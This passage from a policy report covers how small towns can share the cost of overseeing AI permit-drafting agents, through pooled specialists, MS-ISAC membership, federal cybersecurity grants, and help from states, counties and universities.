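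Towns can share much of the work. Suppose several towns hire one specialist for $100,000 a year, including benefits, to take over IT upkeep and repeat the tests. Without the specialist, that work takes each town 126 hours, worth about $5,000. If ten towns split the cost, each would pay $10,000, so it would be cheaper to do the work themselves. With 20 towns, the cost would be about equal, and a specialist would do the work. With more than 20, each town would save money, as long as one person could still serve them all.

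This works only if the towns use the same product with similar settings. If each has its own vendor, the specialist has to learn 20 systems and will save little time. The towns would still need their own owners and clerks to approve drafts, because a specialist two counties away doesn't know whether the council changed the setback rule last week.

Sharing a specialist might also help with towns that ignore the minimum oversight. A specialist who expected the results of a town's spring test would notice if the town skipped it, which written requirements alone would not reveal. No group of small towns appears to have tried this with agents.

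Sharing documents is easier, and public agencies already do it. The National Academies (2025) point to the GovAI Coalition, which publishes contract templates, as a source of support for agencies adopting AI. The National Academies also advise governments to join collaborations that offer technical assistance and to keep their rules light for low-risk tools. A template saves a town attorney several days of drafting, but the coalition won't provide immediate help when an agent malfunctions.

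### MS-ISAC after federal funding

For about 20 years, small governments had a free shared security service, MS-ISAC. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC, which began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’: Cyber info-sharing center begins ‘next chapters’* (2026).

CISA ended that support in two stages. In March 2025 it cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the services going. The remaining federal funding stopped on September 30, 2025, when CISA's agreement with the center expired, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership.

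Eight months later, membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, a loss of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Of those that remained, 2,895 belonged because their state paid for everyone. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their coverage. Kentucky left after deciding that membership wasn't worth the cost.

The drop in membership somewhat overstates the loss of protection. When membership was free, governments had no reason to resign if they stopped using it, and the center first removed those that used few services. But some towns clearly left because they couldn't pay. The center gives free or discounted membership to only 254 of the 1,592 members in its smallest size class, about one in six.

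The lowest fee is at most $1,495 a year, for organisations with annual budgets under $25 million, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. If the example town falls below that limit, the fee equals the cost of about 37 hours of staff time. In return, the town gets threat warnings, help responding to and investigating attacks, and access to a 24-hour security team. It can also buy extra services.

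Non-members can still get some help for free, including guides to configuring computers securely. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says that non-members can read security advisories on its website, typically within 72 hours of members receiving them by email. In St. Paul, the attempted encryption came three days after the first warning.

Before paying for a membership, a town should check whether it is already covered through its state. By November 2026, 16 states had statewide memberships. These typically include eligible local governments and school districts, according to StateTech (2026). Route Fifty reports a hardship waiver that makes the first year free for governments with budgets under $25 million. A town that pays and later gains coverage through its state can ask for a partial refund, so it has little reason to wait.

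There is little evidence of what membership achieves. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC* page claims that the service has detected and prevented more than 59,000 malware and ransomware attacks, but this count doesn't show whether members suffer fewer successful attacks than similar towns that haven't joined. Still, $1,495 is a small price for having someone to call at 2 a.m., and the example town should probably pay it whether or not it runs an agent.

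CISA argues that local governments don't need it to fund MS-ISAC. In announcing the change, it said it would support them directly with access to grants, free tools and its own experts. A CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency regularly gives state and local partners timely threat intelligence. Direct help could work well, and a town should use any free service it can get. But the administration has cut CISA's staff sharply, many local officials said they doubt how far they can rely on the agency, and the grants are in even more trouble.

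### Federal grants

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025, the same month MS-ISAC's federal funding ended. Congress had created the programme in 2021 to run for four years, and states had to direct 80% of the money to local services. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the House passed the PILLAR Act to fund the programme through 2033, but that the bill stalled in the Senate. Technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the programme in early November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

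In June, associations of state and local officials asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, roughly the programme's past average. If states spread the local share evenly over the country's nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, each would get about $6,200, less than the $7,520 of staff time needed to oversee a drafting agent. The money would do more good if states spent it on services that many towns could share.

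Some money from earlier years is still available. The Wisconsin Division of Enterprise Technology's *Cybersecurity Grants* page lists a deadline of October 30, 2026 for applications for the 2024 funding. Wisconsin waived the 30% applicant contribution for that funding, but applicants still have to contribute 40% for the 2025 money, which is $4,000 for a town with a $10,000 project. A North Dakota official told StateScoop that these rising contributions had made the programme untenable for many local governments.

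Towns can apparently use the grants for MS-ISAC, though the rules have changed. FEMA, which helps run the programme, objected to membership fees that bundle several services, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. The Center's later *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says governments can spend grant money on both membership and services. A town should get its state's confirmation in writing before relying on this.

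### Help closer to home

A town that can't count on federal money may find help from its state, its county, a regional security centre or a university. These sources suit different parts of the work.

| Source of help | What it could do for the example town's agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State | Negotiate contracts, write shared tests and watch for attacks at night | Works from far away and may not know local rules |
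| County | Manage the agent's login and answer the stop button at night | A break-in at the county could reach every town it serves |
| Regional security centre | Watch several towns' alerts and send someone in person | Exists only in some places |
| University clinic | Try hostile attachments and review permissions | Students leave at the end of term and aren't on call |

States have the best evidence that their help works. Minnesota's free monitoring stopped six critical incidents at local governments in 2025, and Texas had finished its work at all 23 affected local governments a week after the 2019 attack. States also have more experience with AI policy than most towns. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that 88% of states had AI policies, guardrails or similar requirements in 2025, and that 84% tracked how agencies use AI. A state could share its policies with towns at little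 cost.

Counties are closer and may already run some of a town's systems. Suisun City's long stay in its county's emergency centre shows a county can take over an essential service at short notice, but it is little evidence of how well a county would supervise software every day.

Texas has opened regional security centres at public universities, beginning with Angelo State, where students help monitor local governments' networks. Elsewhere, supervised students at university clinics offer free security assessments. A class could run the example town's 20 difficult questions and hostile attachments in a few afternoons, and the students would learn from it. Comparable figures for attacks prevented by these centres and clinics are hard to find.

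None of these services appears to supervise towns' AI agents yet. Most of them look for intruders, not for errors such as an agent sending a resident the wrong setback. Even Minnesota's monitoring would miss an agent that misused its own login. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI to strengthen state and local cyber defences. That could help MS-ISAC's members find attackers sooner, but it wouldn't check a permit agent's work.

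Existing services could take on some of the oversight without much new training. A security team that already answers the phone at night could disable an agent's login when an alert arrives, and it wouldn't need to understand building codes. It could also review the agent's permissions, which is ordinary security work. The permit office still has to judge whether the agent's replies are correct, since that isn't security work.

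Shared help also creates a serious risk. A county that held administrator logins for 20 towns' agents would be as attractive a target as the company through which attackers reached the Texas towns in 2019. Each town should therefore let the outside helper read a copy of the agent's log and switch the agent off, but not change records or reach the backups. An attacker who broke into the helper's systems could still do harm by stopping 20 agents and reading their logs, but could not use that access to encrypt the towns' files.

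The example town should start by asking its state whether it has an MS-ISAC membership and its county whether someone can take alerts at night. If the county says no, the agent can stop at five o'clock. If nobody outside the office can review the agent's permissions, it should draft but not act. And if the staff can't find almost four hours a week for oversight, on top of the time the clerk spends reading drafts, the town shouldn't run the agent.
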